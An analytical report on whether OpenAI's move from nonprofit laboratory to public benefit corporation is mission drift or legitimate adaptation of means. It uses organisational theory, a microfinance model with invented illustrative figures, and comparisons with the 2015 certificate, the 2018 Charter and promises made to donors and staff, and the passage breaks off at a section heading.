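# How to tell mission drift from legitimate adaptation of means at OpenAI

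## OpenAI's stated purpose and the changes in dispute

OpenAI, the American artificial intelligence company best known for the chatbot ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. By June 2026 it was worth $852 billion, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the company's board. Critics think OpenAI now pursues commercial success instead of its stated purpose, which this report calls "mission drift". OpenAI's leaders reply that they kept the purpose and changed only the means, namely the funding, legal form and methods of work.

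The founders filed OpenAI's certificate of incorporation in Delaware in December 2015. Under its purpose clause, OpenAI would fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology for the public's benefit, seek to open-source the technology where applicable, and do so for nobody's private gain. OpenAI's *Our structure* now gives the purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

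Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly an AI system with the full breadth of human ability, though people in the field disagree about what qualifies. OpenAI's 2018 definition is a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Journalists often use looser definitions. ABC News, for example, describes AGI as AI "that surpasses humans at many tasks", which existing systems arguably already do. The vagueness matters because some of OpenAI's promises were to take effect only once AGI existed or was close.

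OpenAI reworded its mission several times between the first version and the present one. American charities describe their mission each year in a public tax return, and Gioino (2026) compared OpenAI's returns for 2016 to 2024 in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. In the 2016 return, OpenAI said its goal was to advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". OpenAI kept that last phrase in every return through 2023. The 2024 return, which became public in November 2025, omits the phrase and also the word "safely", which was in the mission sentence in the 2022 and 2023 returns.

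The dispute involves two legal forms, the nonprofit and the public benefit corporation. A nonprofit has no owners. It can earn money and own a profitable business, but it must spend the proceeds on its purpose, and state attorneys general can enforce this. The management scholar Alnoor Ebrahim, in *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*, adds that its board members cannot take a share of the earnings. A public benefit corporation is in most respects an ordinary company that has shareholders, can pay them dividends, and can list on a stock exchange. However, its directors must consider a stated public purpose and other people's interests alongside the shareholders' returns. As Ebrahim notes, the board decides how to weigh these, so the duty is fairly soft.

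### The changes in order

- December 2015: Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit laboratory. According to Ebrahim, the plan was to benefit society by making its findings public and free of royalties.
- April 2018: OpenAI published its Charter, a statement of principles that also introduced the present wording of the mission. In its stop-and-assist clause, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first.
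- March to July 2019: OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control, with a profit cap that limited investors' returns, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. Microsoft has since raised its commitment to $13 billion, of which it had paid $11.9 billion by June 2026.
- November 2023: The nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and within five days OpenAI had agreed to bring him back under a largely new board.
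- Late 2024: Investors put in $6.6 billion on a condition that Ebrahim describes: the money would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company with uncapped returns.
- December 2024: OpenAI announced a plan under which a public benefit corporation would run the whole business. The nonprofit would hold shares and do charitable work in health care, education and science.
- May 2025: OpenAI withdrew the part of the plan that ended nonprofit control, but kept the part that removed the profit cap. That September OpenAI said that the nonprofit's future stake would exceed $100 billion.
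- 28 October 2025: OpenAI completed its recapitalization, an exchange of the old claims on its profits for ordinary shares, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware had obtained a set of conditions. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation.
- 8 June 2026: OpenAI announced that it had filed confidential paperwork with the US securities regulator for an initial public offering, the first sale of a company's shares to the general public. It said it had not settled the timing and that "it may be a while".

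The offering has not happened yet. At a conference in early November, Brockman, now OpenAI's president, gave 2027 as the year the company expects to be ready (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), the company now expects to list in the first half of that year and is trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a target valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it wanted $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but it lowered both figures when investors were less interested than it had expected.

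### Who owns OpenAI and who controls it

When the recapitalization closed, the Foundation held about 26% of OpenAI Group, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. These stakes determine how much each holder receives if the company pays out its profits or someone buys it. In most companies, they also determine control, because shareholders elect the directors with one vote per share, and the directors appoint the chief executive and make the largest decisions. At OpenAI Group, however, only the Foundation has special voting rights, which let it appoint every director and replace any of them at any time.

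Some press accounts treat share of ownership as a measure of control. Gioino wrote that the nonprofit "ceded 74% control". Ebrahim also infers that the board gave up nearly three-quarters of its control, although he lists the Foundation's right to appoint the Group's whole board. OpenAI's history contradicts this inference. From 2019 to 2025, the nonprofit had full management control of the business with about 2% of the equity, according to reports from 2023. If share of ownership measured control, the recapitalization would have increased the nonprofit's control about thirteenfold, even though it already had full control.

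The 2% figure comes from Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), the work of a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring. The statement includes a comparison of the old structure, the abandoned plan and the outcome, and it is a better guide than the 26% to what the nonprofit really lost. These are the rows that bear on control and ownership:

| | 2019 to October 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
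|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control of the business | Full, at management level | None beyond a minority shareholder's rights | Appoints all directors; approves safety and security decisions |
| Mission ranks above profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit governs AGI once it exists | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | About 2% of equity, plus all profits above the cap | Reportedly about $30 billion, or 9–19% | 26% of equity, plus a warrant |

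So the Foundation did lose control, but its shareholding doesn't show over which decisions. Before October 2025, the mission came first in every decision. The Group's directors may now balance it against shareholders' returns when they decide on pricing, products, lobbying or hiring, but on safety and security they must still consider only the mission. The Safety and Security Committee, part of the Foundation's board, can also halt the release of a model, even if the model falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

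The other loss concerns AGI, which OpenAI had once reserved for the nonprofit to govern and excluded from Microsoft's licence, so it could still choose never to sell it. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's models now runs through 2032 and includes any human-level system, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains.

Shareholders also have one power over the board, which is to remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. Not For Private Gain warns that they could use it against directors who take the mission too seriously. The threat looks modest for now. If every share counts equally in such a vote, then at the October 2025 percentages a removal that the Foundation opposed would need about nine-tenths of all the other shares, so Microsoft could block it by also voting no. Even if the removal succeeded, the Foundation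 would name the replacement. But the Foundation's share of the vote shrinks each time OpenAI issues new shares to others, as it would in a stock market listing.

The overlap between the two boards is a more immediate weakness. At the recapitalization, the Foundation had eight directors: Altman and seven whom OpenAI counts as independent. All but Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the Group's board. OpenAI promised that within a year a second director would serve only the Foundation. The power to dismiss the Group's directors therefore lies mostly with those directors themselves. Not For Private Gain argues that if they became loyal mainly to the business, the Foundation's control would mean nothing in practice. Ebrahim also doubts that they can oversee themselves. This objection is much stronger than the one about the 26% stake, and it would hold even if the Foundation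 owned every share.

The stakes have changed slightly since October 2025. Microsoft put its interest at about 25% in its annual report for the year to 30 June 2026. When a company sells new shares, holders who buy none end up with a smaller percentage, so the Foundation's stake has probably fallen too. If it fell at the same rate as Microsoft's, it would now be about 24%. A New York Times report of 1 December 2026, excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), still used the October 2025 figure of 26%. The Foundation started 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended the year with $140.2 billion in equity and rights to a further $26.8 billion in shares, which the 26% doesn't include.

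OpenAI has described one such right, a warrant, which is a contract to receive shares later. The Foundation will receive shares if the Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the number of shares will increase with the price. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this gives the Foundation, which is responsible for caution, a reason to prefer speed. None of these changes in ownership stakes affects who appoints the board.

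### Two readings of the record

OpenAI's leaders hold that everything in the chronology served one unchanged purpose. In *Built to benefit everyone*, board chair Bret Taylor (2025) wrote that OpenAI "remains a nonprofit dedicated to that same mission" and that the nonprofit is still in control. The leaders argue that developing AGI takes more computing power than donations could ever cover, and that investors who supply tens of billions of dollars want shares with an ordinary upside. Altman has called a public listing the most likely path for the same reason, and the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, points out that public markets are far larger than private ones. On this view, a laboratory that cannot pay for the computers will have little influence over how AGI arrives, so someone who cared only about the 2015 purpose might well have made the same changes. Taylor adds that the nonprofit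 benefits from the company's success because its shares rise with the business and fund its philanthropy, beginning with a $25 billion commitment to health research and to making society more resilient to AI. OpenAI says of its mission statement that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal".

Critics argue that commercial goals, once a means, have displaced OpenAI's mission. Musk, a co-founder and early donor who now has a competing AI business, sued to remove Altman and undo the conversion. He lost in May 2026 because the jury found that he had sued too late. Twelve former employees submitted a brief in his case in April 2025, arguing that nonprofit control was essential to the mission and that giving it up would betray the people who had joined because of it. Ebrahim reads the deletion of "safely" and of the line about financial return as a sign that OpenAI now ranks profit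 above safety, and concludes that the board has "apparently abandoned its mission of safety". Not For Private Gain calls the October 2025 outcome a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan, but still contrary to the charitable mission. It argues that nonprofit governance of AGI was part of the original end, that the 2019 subsidiary existed only to finance that end, and that the restructuring raised commercial goals "from means to end".

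Ebrahim also denies that OpenAI had to choose this structure. When the Californian health insurer Health Net converted from a nonprofit in 1992, regulators made it transfer 80% of its equity to a foundation, which then had majority control. The Philadelphia Inquirer is a public benefit corporation that belongs to a nonprofit institute. These cases show that a charity can keep most or all of a business that takes outside money. They are weaker evidence about OpenAI, because neither a regional insurer nor a newspaper had to raise tens of billions of dollars against rivals who could offer investors ordinary shares. Nobody outside the negotiations can say with much confidence whether investors would have provided the money on other terms.

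The two sides agree on nearly all of the events and most of the figures. They disagree about why OpenAI's leaders acted as they did, and about whether some of what they discarded belonged to the purpose itself. The chronology can't settle either point, because a sincere organisation short of money and a drifting one could have produced much the same list of dates. Four criteria can do more:

- The ends stayed fixed if OpenAI still pursues in practice what it set out to pursue, whatever has happened to the wording and the legal form.
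- A costly sacrifice, meaning revenue or speed that OpenAI gave up for the mission when it could have kept it, is evidence that the mission still governs decisions.
- Honest disclosure counts in favour of adaptation, since people who change their methods for good reasons can usually announce the change early and give the reasons they really acted on.
- Personal gain counts the other way: the more the people who decided stood to profit from a change, the less weight their own word that the mission required it can bear.

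## What mission drift is, and how it differs from adaptation

Mission drift occurs when the aims an organisation actually pursues move away from the purpose it still claims to serve. Those aims can be seen in where it puts its money and staff, and above all in which aim it favours when two conflict. Adaptation of means is a change in methods, funding or structure made to serve the same purpose better. Outsiders can easily confuse the two. For example, a charity that starts charging for its services may have found a way to help more people, or its managers may have begun to want the fees.

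Mission drift doesn't require bad faith. Leaders may adopt a new aim and hide it, or they may change the aim over years through decisions that each looked reasonable, and sincerely believe it never changed. Drift doesn't have to do harm either, since the new aim could be better than the old one. People who gave money or years of work to the old aim would still have grounds for complaint, because the organisation kept telling them it was pursuing that aim.

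### Four neighbours of drift

Open mission change happens when an organisation announces a new purpose and stops claiming the old one. *Anchors Aweigh* (Grimes, Williams and Zhao, 2019) discusses Google, which set out in 1998 to organise the world's information and later moved into robotics, health and biotechnology. In 2014 its co-founder Larry Page said that Google had "outgrown" its mission statement, and the company soon reorganised as Alphabet. People can object to such a change even when it is open, and charity law limits how far a nonprofit may make one.

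An organisation can also fail at a mission that it hasn't changed. The airline JetBlue promised to bring "humanity back to air travel", then gained a reputation for mistreating passengers, which cost it an estimated $30 million. If its managers were still trying to treat people well but ran the airline badly, they failed without drifting. The same distinction applies to the lawsuits against OpenAI that Ebrahim mentions, in which plaintiffs allege wrongful death and psychological manipulation. If every allegation were true, the cases would show harm, but they would be evidence of drift only if OpenAI had come to accept, for commercial reasons, risks that it would once have refused.

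Hypocrisy from the start differs from drift because the organisation never pursued its stated mission. In greenwashing, for example, a company advertises a concern for the environment that it has never acted on. A critic who believes that OpenAI's founders never meant what they wrote in 2015 is alleging hypocrisy, and needs evidence from the early years. Showing drift instead requires evidence that the organisation changed between its early years and its later ones.

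Goal displacement happens when people come to pursue as an end something they first wanted as a means. The classic account is in the sociologist Robert Merton's *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957). A bureaucracy needs reliable conduct, so it trains its officials to be devoted to the rules, and to be safe it instils more devotion than the work strictly requires. Promotion and pensions then reward compliance. Eventually the officials value the rules for themselves and apply them even where doing so defeats their purpose. In Merton's phrase, "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value". His example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. The naturalisation bureau rejected Balchen's application for American citizenship because his time in Antarctica had interrupted the required five years of continuous residence, even though he had gone there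 on a ship under the American flag, as a member of an American expedition.

Merton was writing about rules, but the same could happen with money. A laboratory that needs revenue to pay for computers hires and promotes people for bringing it in, and after some years may defend revenue even where it no longer helps the research. Not For Private Gain alleges roughly this about OpenAI. The encyclopedia entry *goals-displacement* traces the idea further back, to Robert Michels's study of the German Social Democratic Party, and adds that the substitute goals often serve employees' interests.

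Drift can happen without displacement, as when a large funder introduces an aim that was never a means to anything the organisation wanted. Displacement can also stay inside one department while the organisation as a whole keeps to its purpose, so an OpenAI sales team that cared only about sales would be weak evidence that OpenAI had drifted.

### Perceived drift and actual drift

Grimes and colleagues define drift differently, as a discontinuity that outsiders perceive between an organisation's actions and its image, meaning what they regard as central and distinctive about it. On this definition, an organisation has drifted as soon as outsiders perceive that discontinuity.

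Grimes and colleagues wanted to reconcile two bodies of research. Scholars of organisational identity hold that an organisation loses trust when it acts out of character, while scholars of adaptation hold that an organisation that never changes will not survive. Grimes and colleagues propose that audiences judge organisations separately on authenticity, or how well their actions fit their image, and responsiveness, or how well their actions fit a changing environment. Blockbuster, the American video rental chain, stayed in character by recommitting to its existing business, but it looked unresponsive because it didn't rent DVDs online until 2004, seven years after Netflix was founded.

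Drift in this sense can therefore help an organisation. Grimes and colleagues expect audiences to judge an organisation's authenticity less harshly when a change looks deliberate and well coordinated, because it then seems to extend the old identity. They expect audiences to see the organisation as responsive when the change reaches the core of the business, since small adjustments look like tinkering. They predict that such core changes will come from organisations with very little freedom over their money, because they bend to whoever funds them, and from those with a great deal, because they lack discipline. OpenAI was arguably in the first group in late 2024, when investors made their money conditional on a new structure. These propositions are theoretical, and Grimes and colleagues illustrated them with cases but did not test them.

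They also describe how organisations respond to accusations of mission drift. An organisation can contain the matter by keeping the change quiet or calling it minor. It can justify the change by arguing that it fits the existing mission. Or it can abstract, widening its stated identity until the old and new activities both fit, as Tesla Motors did when it became Tesla. If none of these works, it changes how it governs itself.

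OpenAI has plainly justified its changes, with its leaders saying that new words and methods serve the old goal. It has arguably made its mission more abstract too. In the 2016 tax return that Gioino quotes, OpenAI wrote of building AI "as part of a larger community" and of openly sharing its plans and capabilities. The present mission sentence names only an outcome, and almost any way of working could be said to serve it. But an organisation that had honestly adapted its means would also justify its changes, so OpenAI's justification is little evidence of either drift or adaptation.

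In *Anchors Aweigh?*, a reply in the same journal, Varendh-Mansson, Wry and Szafarz (2020) object that nobody can identify drift without first saying what the mission is. They think Grimes and colleagues assume a single purpose that everyone understands, when most organisations have several. Some organisations keep their missions in separate units, so one group can see a decision as faithful to the mission while another sees it as a betrayal. Others try to combine their missions into a whole, which makes it hard to say what would count as drift. Whether a nanotechnology start-up that shifts money into basic research has neglected its commercial goal or invested in it depends on how the two goals are supposed to fit together, and on whether the audience accepts that account.

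They also disagree about intention. Varendh-Mansson and colleagues cite research in which audiences punished clear, deliberate departures more harshly than accidental ones. They also worry that the 2019 theory fails to distinguish drift from ordinary strategic change, because earlier scholars used "drift" for a slow, unintended process that people often recognise only in retrospect. Grimes, Williams and Zhao (2020) replied in *Beyond hybridity* that their original article had already dealt with the criticism about multiple missions.

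That answer is partly right, since the 2019 article is largely about organisations caught between conflicting values, inside and outside. But the article treats an organisation's image as a consensus about what to expect from it, and OpenAI's audiences don't share one. The investors of late 2024 and the former employees who submitted a brief in Musk's case expected nearly opposite things of the company.

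On the 2019 view, one would ask various audiences what they see, and find that OpenAI has drifted for Ebrahim but not for Bret Taylor, its chair. That describes the dispute without resolving it. On the 2020 view, one must first decide whether OpenAI has one mission, with revenue purely as a means, or two, with commercial success as a separate goal. If it has one, any decision that puts revenue ahead of humanity's benefit departs from the mission. If it has two, some of those decisions are legitimate, and only a lasting shift in the balance between the two would be drift. OpenAI says it has one, so it seems fair to judge it on that basis. But its legal form since October 2025 fits two missions better, because the directors may weigh the public purpose against shareholders' returns on matters other than safety and security.

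The 2020 view also draws attention away from large, dated events such as the restructuring, which OpenAI planned and revised over most of a year. Slow, unintended drift would show up in smaller choices, such as which projects get computing power, how long safety tests last and whom the company promotes, and these leave far less of a public record. The definition at the start of this section covers both deliberate and unintended changes of aim, because both are equally misleading if the organisation still claims the old aim.

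Varendh-Mansson and colleagues add that conflicting values can protect a mission, because people who care about each goal keep the other goals from taking over. If so, the mission may be less protected when those people leave or lose their posts. Ebrahim mentions a report in Platformer, a technology publication, that OpenAI had disbanded its "mission alignment" team. This is weak evidence of drift by itself, because the company may have moved the work elsewhere.

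People can perceive more or less drift than has actually occurred. Ebrahim overestimated how much control the Foundation had lost, because he inferred it from the Foundation's shareholding. OpenAI kept the line about financial return in its tax filings for years after it first took Microsoft's money, so an observer who watched only the wording would have noticed no change.

A perception can also change while the facts remain unknown. In 2011 Muhammad Yunus, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for his work on small loans to the poor, accused several microfinance organisations of "mission drift" towards profit. Varendh-Mansson and colleagues write that this criticism receded once others argued that lenders needed capital from public markets to reach enough poor people. OpenAI's leaders make nearly the same argument about computing power. But when a criticism fades, that shows only that its audience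 found the reply persuasive. To find out whether more poor people got loans, someone has to count them. Grimes and colleagues concede that it "remains unclear" whether drift that audiences approve of is also good for society.

### When the business is also the mission

Drift is easier to detect in some organisations than in others. *The governance of social enterprises* (Ebrahim, Battilana and Mair, 2014) distinguishes two kinds of organisation that pursue a social mission through markets. (Ebrahim later criticised OpenAI.) In TriplePundit's summary, a differentiated hybrid sells to one group of people and spends the profits on another. In an integrated hybrid, the customers are the beneficiaries, so it does good directly through what it sells.

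With a differentiated hybrid, an outsider can track the money going from the business to the beneficiaries and see whether it stops. That check isn't possible with an integrated hybrid, because every sale counts towards both the commercial aim and the mission. Commercial growth then looks like progress on the mission even when it isn't, which can mislead managers as easily as the public.

OpenAI has features of both the differentiated and the integrated patterns. The Foundation's philanthropy is differentiated, because the business creates wealth and the nonprofit gives some of it away. But OpenAI's stated purpose concerns AGI itself and whom it benefits, and OpenAI Group pursues that purpose by building the models it sells, so the core of the mission is integrated. Grants for health research, however large, would not make up for the business neglecting the safety of its models.

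Ebrahim and colleagues see hybrids as difficult to govern because they must account for two kinds of performance and answer to several groups with a claim on them. They give the board the main responsibility for setting priorities among these demands. Cornforth (2014), in *Understanding and combating mission drift in social enterprises*, sorts remedies into those that separate commercial and social activities and those that integrate them, for instance through careful selection and socialisation of staff. OpenAI's Foundation and Group are legally separate, but separation can't do much where the same activity is both commercial and social and most of the same people sit on both boards.

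Wolf and Mair (2019), in *Governance in integrated hybrid organizations*, report scholars' complaint that research has dealt almost exclusively with boards and formal controls and neglected other things that can keep an organisation to its mission. A committed staff might be one of them, but OpenAI's history gives reason not to rely on it. In November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave in opposition to the nonprofit's board, whose job was to guard the mission.

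### What a rising average loan can hide

Most attempts to measure drift in integrated hybrids come from microfinance, where researchers have usually relied on average loan size. Poor people borrow small sums, so a rising average suggests that a lender has moved to richer clients. Armendáriz and Szafarz (2011), in *On Mission Drift in Microfinance Institutions*, explain why this inference is unreliable. They reserve the term "mission drift" for a lender that takes on richer clients because they are profitable and crowds out poor ones. The average can also rise through progressive lending, in which clients who have repaid earlier loans may borrow more, or through cross-subsidy, in which a lender uses profits from richer clients to reach more poor ones.

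Some invented figures show how little the average reveals. A lender starts with 1,000 loans of $100, all to poor clients, and some years later has arrived at either case A or case B:

| Invented figures | Start | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans of $100 to poor clients | 1,000 | 1,500 | 750 |
| Loans of $1,000 to richer clients | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| Total lent | $100,000 | $350,000 | $175,000 |
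| Average loan | $100 | $206 | $206 |
| Poor clients as a share of all clients | 100% | 88% | 88% |

The average doubled and total lending grew in both cases, but the number of poor clients rose by half in case A and fell by a quarter in case B. The share of poor clients is the same in both, because case B is case A at half the size, so only the change in the number of poor clients since the start distinguishes them.

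Even that number needs interpretation. In case A, a donor may have paid for the 500 additional loans, rather than the richer clients, and the lender might have reached even more poor people if it had not lent to the richer ones. In case B, the 250 missing clients may have found a cheaper lender or stopped being poor. Armendáriz and Szafarz point out that some regions have few very poor people, so a lender there can appear to have abandoned them.

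Drift is just as hard to identify in real lenders. Critics often cite the Mexican bank Compartamos as a case of it. In 2007 its average loan was $450, compared with $79 at Grameen Bank in Bangladesh, but Mexican incomes were about ten times as high. By Armendáriz and Szafarz's figures, the average loan was about 3% of yearly income per head at Compartamos and nearly 6% at Grameen, so Compartamos's loans were smaller relative to local incomes. Interest rates support the critics, though. Compartamos's revenue was 68% of its outstanding loans, a rough guide to what it charged, while four large Asian lenders that gave poverty reduction as their main mission averaged about 17%. Compartamos said its main mission was to create development opportunities, which is a different baseline for judging drift from Grameen's.

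Armendáriz and Szafarz also built a small mathematical model of when a lender drifts. In slightly simplified notation, a lender with a fixed budget *K* chooses how many poor clients (*N*₁) and richer clients (*N*₂) to serve, so as to make this sum as large as possible:

*N*₁ + *δN*₂, subject to *K* = *c*₁*N*₁ + *c*₂*N*₂

Here *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the net costs of serving one poor and one richer client, after expected repayments. The weight *δ* lies between 0 and 1 and expresses how much the lender values a richer client compared with a poor one. A dollar spent on poor clients adds 1/*c*₁ to the sum, and a dollar spent on richer clients adds *δ*/*c*₂. This leads to three main outcomes:

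- If *c*₂ is negative, richer clients bring in money, and the lender takes them on and spends the proceeds on the poor. This is cross-subsidy.
- If *c*₂ is positive but smaller than *δc*₁, the lender serves only richer clients. This is full drift.
- If *c*₂ is larger than *δc*₁, the lender serves only poor clients.

Suppose that a poor client costs $20 and a richer one $12 (invented figures again). A lender with a *δ* of 0.5 compares $12 with $10 and keeps serving the poor, while a lender with a *δ* of 0.7 compares $12 with $14 and stops serving them. So a modest difference in values, which outsiders can't observe directly, can produce opposite behaviour.

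The cross-subsidy outcome is the most instructive one for OpenAI. When richer clients are profitable, a lender that cares only about the poor (*δ* = 0) and a lender that values all clients equally (*δ* = 1) act the same way. They act differently only when serving a richer client uses up money that could have gone to the poor. An observer therefore learns a lender's priorities mainly from decisions in which revenue and mission conflict.

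The model also omits lenders that want profit for its own sake, the motive OpenAI's critics fear most. Such a lender would take on profitable clients as the others do, so an observer could identify it only by what it did with the proceeds.

### What to count at OpenAI

So growing revenue alone can't show that OpenAI has drifted. Revenue would grow whether ChatGPT sales were paying for safer and more widely shared AI or had replaced that aim. To tell which is happening, one needs a measure of progress toward the aim, equivalent to the number of poor clients.

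The total number of users is a poor measure because it corresponds to the lender's total number of loans. A better measure would track what a purely commercial company would neglect. Two candidates appear in OpenAI's tax returns for 2022 and 2023, as Gioino quotes them: safe AI technology, and benefits "as widely and evenly distributed as possible".

For distribution, one could count the people who benefit from OpenAI's technology but will never be profitable customers, for example because they are too poor to pay. For safety, one could track how much computing power and staff time goes to safety research, how thoroughly OpenAI tests a model before release, and how often it delays or abandons a release because of the risk. In each case, one can ask what Armendáriz and Szafarz ask about lenders, which is whether the profitable work has crowded out the work that serves the mission or paid for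 more of it.

The analogy is weaker for safety than for distribution. A $100 loan helps a poor client equally however many rich clients the lender has, whereas safety work has to keep up with the power of the models. Imagine a laboratory that once gave safety research 20 of its 100 units of computing power and now gives it 50 of 1,000. By the microfinance standard nothing has been lost, because the amount has grown two and a half times. But if the models have become ten times as hard to make safe, the laboratory now does a quarter as much safety work relative to the need. Its leaders could truthfully say that safety research was getting more computing power than ever, even though critics would be right that its share had fallen from 20% to 5%. Neither figure is enough to establish whether the laboratory has drifted, because that depends on how much safety work the newer models require, and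 researchers disagree about that.

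## Whether the ends stayed fixed while the means changed

In May 2025 OpenAI's lawyers wrote to California's attorney general, whom a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations had asked to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. The letter, OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), is probably the fullest defence of the changes. In it the lawyers wrote that the charitable mission "has remained its North Star" while the structure evolved to pursue it. Their reasoning amounts to three premises and a conclusion:

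1. OpenAI's end is that AGI benefits all of humanity.
2. OpenAI has had that end since 2015.
3. Each change in its funding, structure and methods served that end.
4. Therefore OpenAI adapted its means and didn't drift.

Even if the premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. A change counts as adaptation only if OpenAI made it for the sake of its purpose, but a change can serve that purpose by accident. For example, an executive who wants a stock market listing to get rich may end up funding more safety research. So the defence needs the stronger claim that OpenAI's leaders made each change because they judged it better for that purpose than the alternatives.

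The claim that OpenAI has had this end since 2015 is open to doubt. The lawyers wrote that the founders adopted the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, but they cited the 2018 Charter for the wording. The original certificate of incorporation, included in the *Initial Registration Form* (2017) that OpenAI filed with California's charity registry, doesn't mention AGI. The description of its work that OpenAI added in 2017 doesn't mention it either, and gives the goal as research that will "advance digital intelligence". An open letter by Not For Private Gain (2025) dates the amended certificate, which contains the present mission sentence, to 23 April 2020. One can reasonably read the older wording as an early draft of the same idea, since both concern AI that serves the public, but the argument treats this interpretation as a fact.

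The lawyers also described the mission inconsistently within their own letter, as ensuring that AGI benefits everyone, as "developing safe AGI for the benefit of humanity", and as building AGI. If the end is that AGI benefits humanity, OpenAI could achieve it by helping another laboratory, but if the end is that OpenAI builds AGI, helping a rival to get there first would be a failure. The Charter clearly supports the first reading, since it says OpenAI would "consider our mission fulfilled if our work aids others" to achieve the outcome. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* likewise argues that building AGI is not the mission.

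The difference affects the lawyers' main justification, that better-funded companies would have overtaken OpenAI if it had not raised more capital. Being overtaken harms the mission only if the companies in front would serve humanity less well than OpenAI. The lawyers argued that they would, citing xAI, Meta and Google. They left out Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded with safety as its stated priority, and about which the argument is much harder to make.

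### An end so broad that nothing counts against it

"AGI benefits all of humanity" is so broad a description, and so much of the benefit it refers to lies in the future, that almost any decision fits it. OpenAI could justify either selling ChatGPT or giving it away, since both spread the benefits of AI. It could justify publishing research so that everyone can use it, or withholding research to keep it from people who would misuse it. It could also justify staying a nonprofit to keep the profit motive out, or bringing in investors to pay for the computers.

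OpenAI could have made the opposite choice at every turn and still claimed that only the means had changed, so the claim is not evidence that the ends stayed fixed. The mission statement does rule out building AGI for the benefit of a few owners, but an observer might not be able to tell that this was happening until AGI existed and somebody had begun to collect the gains.

Critics can cheat in the other direction by describing the end too narrowly. If OpenAI's end was to run a nonprofit laboratory that gives away its code, then hiring a sales team was drift by definition. Either side can win the argument by choosing its description after the fact. It is fairer to hold OpenAI to the descriptions it gave in advance to people whose money, work or trust it wanted.

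### Three baselines

The free version of ChatGPT counts strongly in OpenAI's favour under the 2015 certificate, because distributing AI technology was part of the stated purpose. According to the lawyers' letter, more than 500 million people were using ChatGPT in May 2025. The promise to open-source the technology is harder to apply, since OpenAI qualified it with the words "when applicable". Safety hardly matters under the certificate, because the founders didn't mention it in the purpose clause. OpenAI also irrevocably dedicated its property to the stated purposes. The difficulty for OpenAI is the line that the corporation "is not organized for the private gain of any person". OpenAI has kept to the literal meaning of that line, since the nonprofit still exists and has no owners. Someone who reads it more broadly will say that OpenAI defeated its purpose by moving nearly all the work into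 a company with shareholders.

In the Charter, OpenAI anticipated "needing to marshal substantial resources" and publishing less, so the 2019 subsidiary and the growing secrecy don't by themselves contradict it. But OpenAI also wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and promised to act diligently to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders. The clearest departure from the Charter is the new rule that lets OpenAI Group's directors weigh shareholders' returns against the mission, except on safety and security, because a duty that directors may balance against others isn't primary.

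Donors and staff could also rely on what OpenAI told them less formally. In its 2016 tax return and 2017 registration, OpenAI said it had no need for financial return and wanted to share its plans openly. Former employees who submitted a brief in Musk's case called nonprofit control a "fundamental safeguard ensuring OpenAI would never stray" from its mission, and OpenAI's lawyers quoted that line in support of the 2019 structure. OpenAI has moved further from these statements than from any other baseline. They are also the hardest baseline to define, because different people relied on different statements, and "wants to" expresses a hope as much as a promise.

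| Change | 2015 certificate | 2018 Charter | Promises to donors and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing less | Arguable, because of "when applicable" | Consistent, if the reason is safety or security | Departure |
| Taking investors who expect returns | Arguable | Consistent, if OpenAI limits conflicts of interest | Departure |
| Letting directors weigh returns against the mission | No bearing | Departure, except on safety and security | Departure |
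| Removing "safely" from the mission sentence | No bearing | Consistent, because the 2018 sentence never had the word | Departure in wording |
| Giving up stop-and-assist, if OpenAI has done so | No bearing | Departure | Departure for staff who joined after 2018 |

The Charter is the best single baseline. OpenAI wrote it before taking any investor's money, and most of its current staff joined later. OpenAI also agreed in October 2025 that the new company would publish the Charter, so it can hardly object that the document is obsolete. The drawback is that this baseline doesn't count anything that changed between 2015 and 2018 as drift, most importantly the retreat from openness. Someone who gave money in 2016 has good reason to use the older statements instead.

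The baseline must stay the same, whichever one is chosen. If each new statement becomes the standard for the next, an organisation can move arbitrarily far from its original mission through a series of small changes. The mission statements in OpenAI's tax returns, which Willison (2026) compares year by year in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, changed in this way. In the 2018 return, OpenAI removed the sentence about building AI as part of a larger community and sharing its plans. In 2021 it replaced the aim to "help the world build safe AI technology" with a goal of developing and deploying such technology itself. Neither edit looks dramatic beside the previous year's text, but the 2024 statement omits the 2016 statement's references to community, openness, safety, the even distribution of benefits and freedom from the need to generate financial return.

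### When a means is part of the end

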